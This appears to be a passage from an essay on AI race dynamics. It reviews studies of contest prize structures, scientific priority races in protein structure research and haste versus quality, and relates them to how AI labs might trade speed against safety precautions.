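Few studies have randomly assigned different prize structures to people doing creative work. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, did so in a software contest they ran with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a life-science company. Students and technology company employees in Baja California, Mexico, had 54 hours to design a way for small clinics and laboratories to access expensive medical equipment. Of the 132 entrants, 93 were individuals and 39 were teams.

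Half the entrants competed for a single prize of $15,000, and the other half for ten prizes with the same total value: $6,000, $3,000, $1,500, $900 and six of $600. Entrants chose whether to work in a team before they knew which prizes they would compete for, and the judges did not know which group a project came from. In an earlier version of the paper, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) put $15,000 at about 79 per cent of a Mexican software developer's annual income.

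| | One prize | Ten prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants who submitted a project | 33% | 30% |
| Average overall rank (higher is better) | 2.74 | 2.43 |
| Average rank for novelty (higher is better) | 3.21 | 2.61 |

Only the difference in novelty is statistically significant. A gap at least this large would arise by chance 4 per cent of the time, and the sample was just 42 submitted projects. The single prize had no significant advantage in the judges' other scores, which covered how well the projects worked, how easy they were to use, how widely they could be applied and how well they met the challenge.

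About the same proportion of entrants submitted a project whether there was a single prize or several, although contest theory suggests that a single prize discourages weaker entrants. Among teams, the rate was 23 percentage points higher with a single prize, but that estimate is so uncertain that chance could easily explain the difference. Most entrants, including the winner of the $15,000 prize, said they would have preferred several prizes.

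Graff Zivin and Lyons think the single prize encouraged people to take a chance on unproven ideas. That was probably good in this contest, where the most anyone could lose was a weekend's work. The same willingness would be less welcome in a lab deciding whether to deploy a powerful model. Because the contest did not measure safety, it is evidence about the benefits of unequal prizes but not about their danger.

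The ten-prize contest was also far from equal sharing. First place paid twice as much as second, a prize gap of a half, and about half of the submitted projects won nothing. If the prizes had been equal, the difference in novelty might have been larger, or people might have had so little to gain that fewer took part.

### How much the runner-up keeps

Scientists often describe the race to publish as winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, researchers must deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months. Hill and Stein used the database's dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams independently solved the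 same structure before any of them could see another's result.

The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than it would have if it had come first, and 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total. If we treat citations as the prize, the prize gap was about 0.21, far from winner-take-all. The losing project was only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published in a journal, but nearly 20 per cent less likely to be published in one of the top ten.

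Losing also affected careers. Scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer. Five years later, losers were about 6 per cent less likely to still be adding structures to the database. The gap between winning and losing can thus be wider for people with no reputation, and the same may be true of a new lab with no other business.

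Reputation sometimes mattered more than being first. A well-known laboratory received 65 per cent of the citations when it beat a little-known one, but a little-known winner received only 46 per cent, less than the well-known laboratory it had beaten. Similarly, a large technology company might reach AGI second and still win more customers than a smaller rival.

But credit is easier to share than a market. A scientist can cite two papers as easily as one, while a business may not want to pay for two AI systems that do the same work. These losing teams had also nearly finished when they were beaten. Teams that were beaten earlier, after starting their experiments but before depositing a result, took 1.4 years longer to finish and often added more structures or analysis to make their papers worth publishing. The small gap in the main sample is therefore a better guide to a close race between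 leading labs than to the prospects of a lab that is years behind.

Much of the citation gap came from journal editors' decisions. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4 per cent. Some journals now still consider a paper submitted within a grace period after a rival's is published, much as Henry's proposal would let a later inventor share a patent. Editors can do this because they award part of the prize, but nobody has a comparable role in the race to AGI.

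The scientists expected to lose much more than they did. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average predicted a 59 per cent loss of citations and a 27 per cent chance of being beaten between submission and publication. The actual chance was about 3 per cent.

A mistake of this size could matter a great deal in an AI race. In Armstrong and colleagues' case without information, two labs with µ = 1 take full precautions if they know the prize gap is 0.21, but accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if both believe it is 0.59. Reliable information about how well runners-up do could therefore reduce the danger without anyone having to share the prize, unless the first lab really did stand to take everything.

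### Haste and quality in protein research

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two scientists who each decide how long to spend on a project without seeing the other's progress. More time improves the result but raises the risk of coming second. The scientists finish sooner, with worse results, when the reward for first place is much larger than for second, when a rival is likely to be in the race, and when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

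To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked before anyone finished it. They did this by predicting the structure's citations from what scientists already knew about the protein, such as which organism it came from and how many papers had discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations. The more promising projects were 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, an increase of about 60 per cent. Researchers also finished them more than two months sooner (the average project took about 21 months). The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, as measured by their precision and their fit to the experimental data.

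The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. When Hill and Stein compared only projects led by the same scientist, the drop in quality was about a quarter smaller but still clear, while the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. They also controlled for the proteins' size and complexity, since promising proteins might be harder to solve, but this made little difference.

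In Hill and Stein's model, a larger prize attracts more people to a project, and the greater chance of having a rival makes everyone hurry. If the number of rivals and the division of the prize stay the same, a larger prize does not change how carefully they work, which is also true in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A bigger expected reward for AGI could likewise make labs hurry by drawing new ones into the race, even if the reward itself did not change how existing labs behave.

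The harm from hasty work in this field was expensive but mostly reversible, because later teams usually produced better versions of the poor structures. Redoing a typical structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that since the database began in 1971, researchers have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion improving structures that competition had made worse. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A lab that skipped a safety test might not get a chance to correct its mistake, so it has a stronger reason for care than a biologist has. But part of the harm from a poor structure, like much of the harm from a catastrophe, falls on people outside the team that hurried.

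Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked researchers from several fields about a project and varied how competitive the project was said to be. Those who believed the competition was intense expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This suggests that the perceived threat of a rival is enough to reduce care, and not only in protein research, though people may behave differently when their own work is at stake.

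Structural genomics groups provide the closest thing to a comparison between different rewards for being first. These publicly funded teams aim to solve a wide variety of protein structures for other scientists to use, and they care less about publishing first. About 20 per cent of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent of those from other laboratories. The quality of their structures also fell less as projects became more promising, as one would expect if competition for credit causes much of the decline elsewhere. But these groups also differ from other laboratories in their funding and aims, so the weaker reward for being first may not explain the whole difference in quality.
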